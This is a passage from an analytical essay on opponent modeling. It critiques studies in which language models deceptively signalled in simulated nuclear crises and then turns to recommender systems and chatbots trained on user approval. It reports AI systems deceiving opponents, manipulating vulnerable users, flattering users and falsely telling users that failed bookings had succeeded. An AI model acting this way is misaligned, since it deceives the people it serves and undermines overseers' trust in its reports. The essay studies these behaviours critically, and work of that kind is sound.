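A profile also falls well short of an opponent model. A politician's posts show what he wants voters to think, but they may not show what he would do in a crisis. Since Argyle found little advantage in tailoring a persuasive message to the individual, thousands of profiles might add less than GoLaxy's customers expect, though they could be more useful for choosing whom to approach.

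### Why a government is harder to model than an infantry team

RAID's developers held 20 to 30 war games in each experiment and could always hold more. Kott explains that they used simulations because they found very few real battles with reliable enough data on where the enemy had been. Data on government crises are even scarcer.

Suppose a leader has faced three serious crises and backed down in two. If a modeler starts with no opinion about how often he backs down, Bayes' rule gives a best estimate of 60 percent, with a 95 percent range from 19 to 93 percent. With 200 retreats in 300 crises, the range would be about 61 to 72 percent. No leader has faced 300 crises, and this leader's three probably involved different opponents, weapons and advisers.

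Even a long record might not reveal a leader's preferences, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behavior. For example, two leaders may have never attacked a neighbor, but for different reasons. One doubts that an attack would succeed. The other thinks it probably would, but dreads failure. Then the neighbor withdraws some troops as a goodwill gesture, and both leaders take this as a sign of weakness and conclude that the odds of a successful attack have tripled.

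| | Leader who doubts success | Leader who dreads failure |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of success before the withdrawal | 30 percent | 60 percent |
| Loss from a failed attack, relative to the gain from a successful one | 1 | 6 |
| Chance of success needed to attack | 50 percent | 86 percent |
| Believed chance of success after the withdrawal | 56 percent | 82 percent |
| Decision | Attacks | Does not attack |

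The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Both leaders had the same record of restraint, so the neighbor could not have used a model fitted only to their past behavior to tell whether the gesture was safe. A spy or a private conversation might have revealed this. Kallisti's plan to model beliefs and rewards separately is therefore sensible, but public behavior alone may not provide enough evidence to separate them.

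Opponents also change their strategies. In the *Theory of Mind* notice, DARPA asked for a way to break a strategy down into "basis vectors," or component patterns, and track how it shifts. For example, a model might represent a government's strategy as 70 percent matching its rival's moves and 30 percent waiting, and track changes in those proportions. This can work if the government moves between familiar patterns, but the model can only represent a new pattern as a mixture of the ones the modeler included.

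DARPA's program *DISCORD* (2026), for which it invited proposals in May 2026, is meant to generate a wide range of tactics so that commanders can act in ways adversaries cannot "accurately predict". If a rival builds something similar, a model trained on its past behavior will lose accuracy just as its officers start using the new tactics.

### Misleading the modeler

A government that knows it is being modeled can also choose its behavior to mislead the model. Suppose a modeler wants to know whether a government would stand firm in a major crisis and thinks the chances are even. He looks at how it handles border incidents. Firm governments answer an incident with force 80 percent of the time, he believes, and weak ones 20 percent. The government answers three incidents in a row with force:

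P(firm given three forceful answers) = (0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.256 / 0.260 ≈ 0.98

A weak government that knows about this calculation can use force in all three incidents, where doing so risks little, and so avoid a major crisis that it would lose. The modeler has recorded every incident correctly but is almost certain, wrongly, that the government is strong.

He can allow for such bluffing, but forceful answers from any government then become much weaker evidence that it is firm. If he thinks that one weak government in five bluffs by always answering with force, the chance that a weak government answers forcefully three times rises from 0.8 percent to about 21 percent. After three such answers, his estimate that the government is firm falls from 98 percent to 71 percent.

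An analyst could correctly describe a government's strategy and still have no good guess about its next move. The attacker in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* similarly knew the defender's strategy but was left undecided.

Researchers have begun to train AI systems for this kind of deception. *Playing Along* (2026) trains AI defenders to act as double agents that mislead an attacker, and studies which rewards help them work out what the attacker believes. The training made the defenders better at misleading attackers. The scenarios are artificial and involve no real users, but the paper acknowledges that others could reverse the goals and use similar training for attack.

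### What current predictions measure

AI now forecasts events about as well as the best people. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus. The gap was 20 points in the spring of 2025. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

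These results make it plausible that AI could help a government estimate whether a rival will mobilize next month. However, forecasting scores are averages over many questions on different subjects, so a system can score very well and still misjudge one secretive leader. Most questions also concern events that nobody is arranging to fool the forecaster.

To steer an opponent, a controller also has to predict how the opponent's decisions would change in response to what he sees. An ordinary forecast might correctly put the chance that a leader will mobilize at 20 percent without showing how that chance would change if he saw a certain troop movement. It might rise to 60 percent, or stay at 20 because he has already decided.

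Models of human choice such as Centaur come closer to modeling an opponent's decisions, because they predict how a person will respond to a given reward or question. But they learn from volunteers, who usually have no reason to hide their preferences. High accuracy on a new group of volunteers shows that people resemble one another in such tasks. It is weak evidence that a model can predict a particular head of government who knows that an opponent is trying to predict him.

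A fair test would require a government to record its predictions of how a particular leader would respond to each of several moves, and then make one of those moves. It would see only his response to that move, and could not repeat the crisis to try the others.

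## Language models as leaders in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can repeat a simulated crisis and make the players write down a prediction before every move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) did this with three language models playing national leaders: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

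The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, while State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Payne told the models that Alpha's leader was cautious and worried about looking weak, and that Beta's was cunning, dramatic and unpredictable.

### Reflect, forecast, signal, act

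Each turn, a model first assesses the situation, including how honest the opponent has been and how well the opponent can predict its moves. It then predicts the opponent's action. Finally, it chooses a public signal of what it will do and a private action that it actually takes, which need not match. Both players choose at the same time.

There are 30 possible actions. Payne gave each one a number for his analysis, but the models saw only descriptions.

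| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, deployments, tests and threats |
| 450 | A tactical (battlefield) nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Wider nuclear strikes |
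| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1,000 | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centers |

The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of 5 points won the game. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won. Any action at 125 or above also carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, which raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended.

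Each player could see the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. Large breaches of a stated intention stayed visible for longer.

### How often the models did what they said

Payne counts a signal as honest if the action is within 50 points of it. The table's rows for particular levels group Claude's moves by the action it took.

| | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
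|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, all moves | 75 percent | 10 percent | 15 percent |
| Gemini, all moves | 50 percent | 24 percent | 26 percent |
| Claude, all moves | 72 percent | 18 percent | 11 percent |
| Claude, actions below 200 | 84 percent | 3 percent | 13 percent |
| Claude, actions from 200 to 500 | 27 percent | 70 percent | 3 percent |
| Claude, actions above 500 | 40 percent | 60 percent | 0 percent |

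Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust while little was at stake and exploited it once the crisis became nuclear. If so, Claude behaved like the trust-game adversary, which repaid investors generously before keeping their money.

Some of this pattern comes from the way Payne measures honesty. Most conventional actions are 10 points apart, while most nuclear ones are 75 to 150 points apart. A leader who announces artillery exchanges (60) but launches all-out conventional war (100) therefore counts as honest, while one who announces a nuclear test (250) but threatens the opponent's forces (350) counts as deceptive, even though those two actions are one step apart.

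Sorting moves by the action taken also creates a misleading pattern. Suppose a player chose its signal and its action by two separate coin tosses, each giving either 100 or 500. Half of its actions at 500 would exceed the signal, and none of its actions at 100 would. The player would appear to keep its word at low levels and break it at high ones, even though it chose at random. These effects cannot explain everything, because Payne reports that Gemini exceeded its signals at every level. But the evidence on Claude's most extreme moves is thin. The percentages imply that only about 6 percent of its roughly 190 moves were above 500, so the bottom row is based on about a dozen decisions.

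It is also unclear what a false signal could achieve. In one passage, Payne describes signals as a way for the players to communicate within a turn. But in his more detailed account of the rules, a player sees the opponent's signal only on the next turn, together with the action. If so, a false signal cannot mislead the opponent about the move it accompanies. The models could still steer each other, but only through their reputations, the record from which each predicts the other's later moves.

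### One game, and two explanations

The end of a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how hard it is to tell a plan from a change of mind. Payne had told each leader that the other side wanted to overthrow its government. The deadline was turn 20, and GPT-5.2 was losing. According to Payne, it had spent 18 turns signaling more force than it used.

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's chosen action | What happened |
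|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Deploy tactical nuclear weapons (175) | The same | As chosen |
| 18 | Nuclear threat (350) | Major conventional operations (80) | As chosen |
| 19 | Multiple nuclear strikes (725) | The same | An accident raised it to strategic nuclear war (1,000) |

Before turn 19, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it said it would. Gemini predicted an all-out conventional mobilization and dismissed the nuclear threats as a bluff. It had learned to discount nuclear signals, much as Israeli commanders had learned to discount Egyptian exercises. GPT-5.2 then launched a nuclear strike, which ended the game.

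Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation to strike when its opponent least expected it. But on the decisive turn, GPT-5.2 signaled the same action it chose. Its private explanation was that it was behind on territory, which alone decided the winner, and had one turn left after this one. It also aimed to match a wider nuclear attack that it predicted from Gemini. The explanation Payne quotes doesn't mention taking advantage of Gemini's expectations. A player that simply became desperate as the deadline approached would have left the same record. Elsewhere, Payne allows that GPT-5.2's surprises may have been an unintended by-product of deadlines.

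The case for a plan is stronger with Claude. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes Claude's reasoning before one sudden escalation: "They likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses". Claude then described the escalation as exploiting that mistaken expectation. It clearly reasoned about its opponent's beliefs and chose a move to exploit them. Claude was also the most accurate forecaster, with an average error of 85 points, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini.

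However, Claude's use of its reputation does not show that it built the reputation for that purpose. None of the early-turn explanations that Payne quotes mentions earning trust in order to break it later. In another game, Claude signaled 175 on the last turn and chose 850. Payne presents its explanation as an admission of the strategy, but Claude wrote that its military position was catastrophic and that accepting the losses would invite challenges elsewhere. Those reasons explain why Claude escalated but do not show that it had been honest earlier in order to deceive later.

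The models' written explanations may also not have produced their moves. Payne had the models write their assessment and forecast before choosing, so they did not invent those parts afterward, but this does not prove that the choice depended on them. A better test would be to hide each player's past signals from its opponent and tell both players so. If Claude still kept its word at low levels of escalation and exceeded it at high ones, it could not be doing so to build a reputation. On the present evidence, Claude most likely noticed and used an advantage it already had. This is opportunism based on a good model of the opponent, and it falls short of choosing the opponent's decision in advance.

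### What the 95 percent refers to

Accounts of the study disagree about what its best-known figure, 95%, measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signaling in the headline and to tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* applies it only to nuclear use.

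In Payne's paper, at least one side signaled with nuclear weapons in all 21 games, and both sides did so in 20 of them (95 percent). Separately, at least one side reached 450 or above, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use, in 20 games (95 percent). The game that stayed below 450 was GPT-5.2 against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond 125.

But "tactical nuclear use" is slightly too strong a label for everything at 450 or above, because that range includes the threats to cities at 850 and 950. Payne reports three such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three separate games and no one used a weapon later in any of them, actual nuclear use occurred in 17 of 21 games, or 81 percent.

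A high share of games can also include a forceful action even when the models show restraint on most turns. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique of the study, points out that even the most aggressive model chose an action at 450 or above at most 11 percent of the time. Games averaged about 31 moves, counting both players. If each move had an independent 10 percent chance of being that forceful, 96 percent of games would contain at least one such move.

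All-out strategic nuclear war (level 1,000) happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000.

### Threats that did not make opponents back down

The opponent de-escalated on the next turn 25 percent of the time after an action at any nuclear level, from signaling upward. For actions at 450 or above, Payne reports a rate of 18 percent in one passage and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. His article for the university instead gives 25 percent as the rate after tactical nuclear use, and Axios repeats this.

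These rates are low, but Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated after an ordinary conventional move. If that baseline was 10 percent, nuclear threats worked better than conventional moves, but if it was 40 percent, they made de-escalation less likely. The measure also misses cases where a threat deterred an opponent that was considering an attack, because nothing visibly changes.

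No model chose any of the eight concessions, though losing models sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of moves.

In one scenario, which resembled a planted warning, Payne told both players that the other was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn 4, writing that the time for preemptive action was running out. Claude, given the same warning in a game against Gemini, noted that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it could start the war it feared. It opened by returning to pre-crisis positions and later won. The games show that the same report can produce opposite decisions, though two games are too few to show that Claude resists false warnings.

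Accidental escalations occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne had prompted the models to consider revealing these accidents, but none told its opponent that a move had been unintended. In the examples he quotes, the opponents treated the accidents as evidence of bad character.

### Whether the game produced the result

The rules favored escalation. The more forceful player gained territory, so a player who conceded on the same turn as an enemy assault lost more ground than one who resisted. Players won by holding territory, regardless of how many people had died. The models may therefore have refused to concede only because conceding made them less likely to win.

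The instructions pushed in the same direction. In the regime-survival scenario, Payne told the players that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. A commenter in nick238's online thread *Shall we play a game?* quotes a complaint that the program's instructions also called nuclear options potentially "important strategic tools". The scenario texts printed in the paper do not contain that line, but they still put the players under considerable pressure.

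The leader profiles shaped the models' behavior too. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" who consciously cultivated unpredictability, but several of his examples come from games in which Gemini played Beta, whose profile already described the leader as unpredictable. In one, Gemini described its own style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase from the profile.

Payne anticipated this kind of objection and replies that some historical framing is useful because it lets the models draw on what they know, that each model played both states, and that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions. This is a good answer to the claim that the instructions determined everything, but the instructions could still have increased overall escalation by making every model more aggressive, even if the models still differed from each other. He also gives no separate honesty figures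 for each state.

The accident rule added escalation that no model had chosen. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents only made actions more forceful and that some of Payne's totals include this accidental escalation. It also criticizes his remark that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach 1,000, which contradicts his statement that GPT-5.2 never chose that action.

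The effect of deadlines is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in one of its six open-ended records and in all eight with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 0.3 percent of the time, though two of the six records come from its game against itself and so are not independent. Its wins are weaker evidence. Against other models, it won none of four open-ended games and six of eight with deadlines, and a split this unfavorable to the open-ended games would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. Even if the difference is real, time pressure may not be the cause. Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and those scenarios also threatened the players with outcomes such as destruction or regime change.

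He also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm conclusions about every pattern. He defends the method mainly by arguing that people already use language models for advice, even though no one proposes to let them make nuclear decisions. Knowing how a model's advice changes with the framing is useful even if the framing is artificial.

### Other games and newer models

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a guest article by Leo Keay published by the British defense institute RUSI, argues that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay simulates specific conflicts, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. He gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, and has it weigh escalation against restraint in hundreds of runs.

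In Keay's simulations, a side usually uses nuclear weapons when it is about to lose a conventional war, not when the state is about to fall. Nuclear use tends to stay limited, and stalemates are more common than victories. He reports similar conclusions from exercises with people. These results make automatic escalation to all-out war look less likely, but the article gives no rates to compare with Payne's. A model supplied with doctrine and past exercises may also reproduce the beliefs of the people who wrote them, so the agreement between the simulations and the human exercises is weaker support than it seems.

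Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate because of the texts they learn from. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the game's objectives instead. They had AI players lead two nuclear powers in a border dispute, without a menu of actions. In the first version, the two sides avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game led to nuclear use.

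They ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have settled the matter, but the result makes it risky to treat Payne's 95 percent as a fixed property of language models. An explicit goal cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 mostly stayed restrained in Payne's open-ended games, while Claude escalated under the same rules. Earlier results also vary. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes a 2024 study in which eight AI-run nations shared one simulated world. Most of the models escalated, but nuclear use was rare.

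As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of Payne's full game with newer models. The closest large study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tests single decisions. It gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

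Between 8 and 23 percent of each model's answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, though only 1.9 percent of the time, and was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 percent. This combination fits the erratic play of the smaller Gemini model in Payne's games. These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's, because each question stands alone and no opponent has been gaining ground for ten turns.

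Jensen and colleagues also found that seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. They asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. If single answers vary this much, a replay of one of Payne's games could easily end differently, and a controller trying to predict a model's next move would face the same uncertainty.

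### The missing human players

Payne's results do not show that language models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, because no human played the game. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that they found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models can be more aggressive and that their answers shift with the scenario. Lamparth's game had no nuclear options and used earlier models.

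*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a game in which fifteen NATO defense attachés and senior military representatives played the alliance against a Russia run by ChatGPT. Such a game can show how officers respond to an AI opponent, but not whether the model was more aggressive than a human would have been in the same role, because the two sides had different forces, aims and instructions.

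Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about language models, and that studying human judgment requires human players. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further, arguing that no wargame using language models should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Both positions are compatible with using Payne's project to test the models themselves. Matlin also describes the danger of a model deciding what its own moves achieve, but this hardly applies to Payne's project, which used fixed rules to calculate the results.

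A fair comparison would give officers the same roles, briefings, options and scoring as the models. RAID's developers made a similar comparison by having one commander fight each battle both with the software and with a human staff. Even in a fair comparison, the officers might use nuclear weapons more readily than a real government would. League and Dawson note that wargames push human players toward action, and an officer who loses a simulated city doesn't suffer the consequences of losing a real one.

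## AI systems that earn reward by changing their users

A recommender system, such as the software that picks the next video on a streaming site, is trained to raise a score, usually based on clicks or viewing time. Unlike the models in Payne's games, it has no opponent and no instructions to prevail. If the score depends on what people do later, and the system's choices affect what they do later, then changing people is one way to raise the score. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training keeps whatever behavior scored well, whether it suited people's tastes or altered them.

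Suppose a site can either show a user the videos he already likes, which earn 0.5 clicks per step, or push a different kind. He clicks on the different kind only 0.3 times per step for the first ten steps, but by then he has acquired a taste for it and clicks 0.8 times per step from then on.

| Steps counted | Clicks from serving his present taste | Clicks from reshaping his taste |
|---|---|---|
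| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 17 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 |

The better strategy depends on the planning horizon, the number of future steps that count toward the score. Training favors leaving the user's taste alone when the horizon is 10 steps and reshaping it when the horizon is 50. Many systems have no fixed cutoff but give later clicks less weight. In this example, reshaping then scores higher if the weight falls by less than about 9 percent per step.

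This is an induced shift rather than reflexive control because nobody picks the new taste in advance, whereas the target square in the choice game was picked beforehand.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge him a higher interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it is about. They distinguish between stable and optimal models. A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data changes nothing. An optimal model has the lowest error of any model when each is measured on the data that its own use produces.

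The original example is a biased coin, but the same reasoning applies to a site that forecasts whether football fans will click on a match report. Suppose fans click 70 percent of the time when the forecast is 50 percent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the click rate by 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because the site displays the report more prominently. The error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0.

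| Model | Forecast | Actual click rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 70 percent | 74 percent | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75 percent | 75 percent | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83 percent | 77 percent | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lower error even though its forecast is off by 6 points and the stable model's is exactly right. This is because the optimal model's exaggerated forecast pushes fans closer to always clicking, and nearly certain behavior is easier to predict.

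Ordinary retraining does not get that far. The site would see 74 percent, forecast 74, see 74.8, and settle at 75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the error measure is well behaved and the model's influence is not too strong. Even the stable forecast has changed the fans' behavior, but its perfect accuracy hides the change. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can actively shape people's behavior and still make forecasts that no practical test can tell apart from the true outcomes.

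The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the goal of performative prediction research as finding models that work well on the data they bring about. Most of this research does not aim to prevent influence, and the optimal model in the table counts as a success by its standard.

### When training finds the incentive

A system can have an incentive to change people but never act on it because its training method does not detect the benefit. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls such an incentive hidden and uses small tests to find out what reveals it. In one test, an action loses half a point now and adds a full point at the next step. A learner that counts only the present reward should never take this action, and ordinary learners almost never did.

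The researchers then added a second layer of training that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners then often took the action that lowered their reward in the present step, although they were still trained only on that step's reward. Learners that had happened to take this action earlier were earning extra points from it when the second layer compared scores, so they were the ones copied.

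The Q-learning algorithm from the choice game failed in three of five runs even without the second layer. It tended to repeat its last action, so the delayed point from one choice arrived while it was making the same choice again, and the algorithm credited the point to the new choice.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing a topic always increases a reader's interest in it, and readers who dislike the top story visit less often. The second layer made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. When recommenders with and without it were equally accurate, the second layer produced more drift only above 60 percent accuracy. Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the result shows that a training method can increase such drift, but it doesn't show that real readers respond this way.

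The simulated site could also become more accurate by driving away readers who were hard to predict, without changing anyone's mind. After a few hundred steps, its audience usually consisted of one type of reader. If a real site's users seem more uniform each year, the site may likewise have lost some users without changing the rest.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should aim for if it can change people's preferences. In their model, a person's evaluation of each event depends on their state of mind at the time, which the system's actions can alter. In one example, a user called Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one the system shows him scores −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. A system rewarded with the sum of these in-the-moment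 scores gains from converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

They prove more generally that if a person's long-run average reward is higher after a change than it could ever be without it, a system that adds up reactions as they occur will favor the change once its horizon is long enough. In the video example, 0.8 is more than 0.5, so the ten poor steps only determine how long the horizon must be.

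A short horizon does not remove every such incentive. Suppose clickbait earns 0.6 clicks now instead of 0.5, but the disappointed user then clicks only 0.2 times per step. A system that maximizes clicks over one step chooses clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait earns 0.8 clicks in total and the alternative earns 1.0, so a system that maximizes over both steps avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

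### Training on simulated approval

A chatbot can influence its users much more directly than a list of videos can, and companies have begun to train chatbots on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects of such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They had other language models play its users, and after each round of conversations they retrained it on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. The conversations began from 128,000 prompts and lasted one or two turns.

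Within a few rounds, the model behaved badly in all four kinds of conversation. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and agreed with extreme political views. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. When a booking tool failed and users could not see the failure, it told them that the booking had succeeded.

At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded such behavior. In therapy-like conversations, the researchers then reduced the share of these users to 2 percent. The model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98 percent appropriate answers. The result held even when the descriptions no longer hinted that these users were gullible.

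A system can gain reward by targeting even a tiny group of users. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable and harmful encouragement raises their approval rate from 10 to 90 percent, average approval rises by only 1.6 percentage points, but the system loses no approval from everyone else as long as it gives them the usual answers. The targeting is also hard to notice, because a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

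The researchers tried two fixes. First, they mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and toxicity. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter had trouble recognizing as harmful.

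The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers call the advice scenario unrealistic because users who made the harmful choice always enjoyed it. Most of the learned behavior exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had. The advice scenario is closest to an induced shift, since the model changed what users did and then benefited from their better mood when they rated the rest of the conversation.

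When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the model did not become much more harmful. The manipulation they found therefore came from systems that looked only one or two steps ahead.

### Training on real users

Companies have since trained chatbots on the reactions of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart from the user. The company then used that prediction as part of the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts increased hearts per reply by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight increased them by 28 percent. Hearts are rare, so the larger increase means about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The chatbot's helpfulness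 score dropped by 4 percent with the small weight and by 16 percent with the larger one.

The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said "bye" in 2.8 percent of replies with the larger weight, up from 0.7 percent. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot could collect more hearts by ending conversations early. In one case, it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The goodbyes changed what users did without necessarily changing what they liked. A reward for time spent in the app would presumably have had the opposite effect and made conversations longer.

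In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its model GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI made several other changes in the same update, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. The company began withdrawing it three days after the launch.

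Users' approval can be a poor guide on other chatbots too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, the risk of a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average. A model that Anthropic had trained to rate answers on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes rated the riskier answer higher.

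A company that trained directly on those ratings would therefore reward some of the riskier conversations. The share of these conversations among rated ones rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. In many of the conversations, users asked for the verdict or the ready-made message themselves, so the chatbot was not always steering them.

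Some sycophancy appears before a model is trained on approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims in the prompt. They mostly did not drop a correct answer because the user objected, but this behavior appeared in every version with further training.

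This work shows that real users reward some behavior that may be bad for them, and that training a chatbot on their reactions makes it do more of what they reward. That the chatbot then changes its users is still mostly an inference, because none of the studies followed the same people over months to see whether their preferences changed.

Developers are getting better at training AI systems against simulated users, which is cheaper than experimenting on real ones. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a model on logs of user activity to predict how a person will react to content, then freezes that model and uses it to train another system to increase engagement. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversaries the same way, but to steer people toward a particular choice. The simulator's predictions improved as the history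 it received for each user grew from 10 to 150 past interactions.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. On simulated social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent and disinformation by 188.6 percent. In a simulated sales task, sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent. This happened even though the models were told to stay truthful. *MIMESIS* (2026), which also trains AI systems on simulated users, warns that a higher reward does not guarantee that the learned behavior benefits anyone, especially when the task is persuasion.

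### Russell's claim about predictability

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that software that maximizes clicks learns what users like and also changes them so that they become easier to predict. He argues that this tends to make people more extreme, because people with extreme political views are more predictable.

The forecasting example supports part of this, since the optimal model gained by making fans more predictable. But a recommender's score usually depends on clicks, not accuracy, and a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but adds nothing to the score. Predictability helps such a recommender only when the user also has strong interests. For example, a user who clicks on half of everything gives it 0.5 clicks per step, while one who clicks on 80 percent of one party's stories and 10 percent of the other's gives it 0.8, provided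 it has learned which party's stories to show him.

The most direct field evidence for Russell's claim comes from Amazon. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) analyzed book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and measured how hard it is for a user to move from one category of books to another. Among users whose preferences changed, moving between categories became significantly harder over the two decades. The finding fits Russell's claim, but it leaves out people whose preferences never changed. The study also had no comparison group of people who bought books without recommendations, and Amazon's customers and catalog changed greatly over the period.

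Empirical findings on whether recommenders narrow what people consume "are often conflicting", according to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026). Some of the studies it reviews find that recommendations reduce the variety of what people listen to over time. In news, some find that recommendations increase polarization, while others find that the effect depends on readers' existing views and on how the system works. This disagreement suggests that recommenders do not reliably push everyone toward a narrow set of interests.

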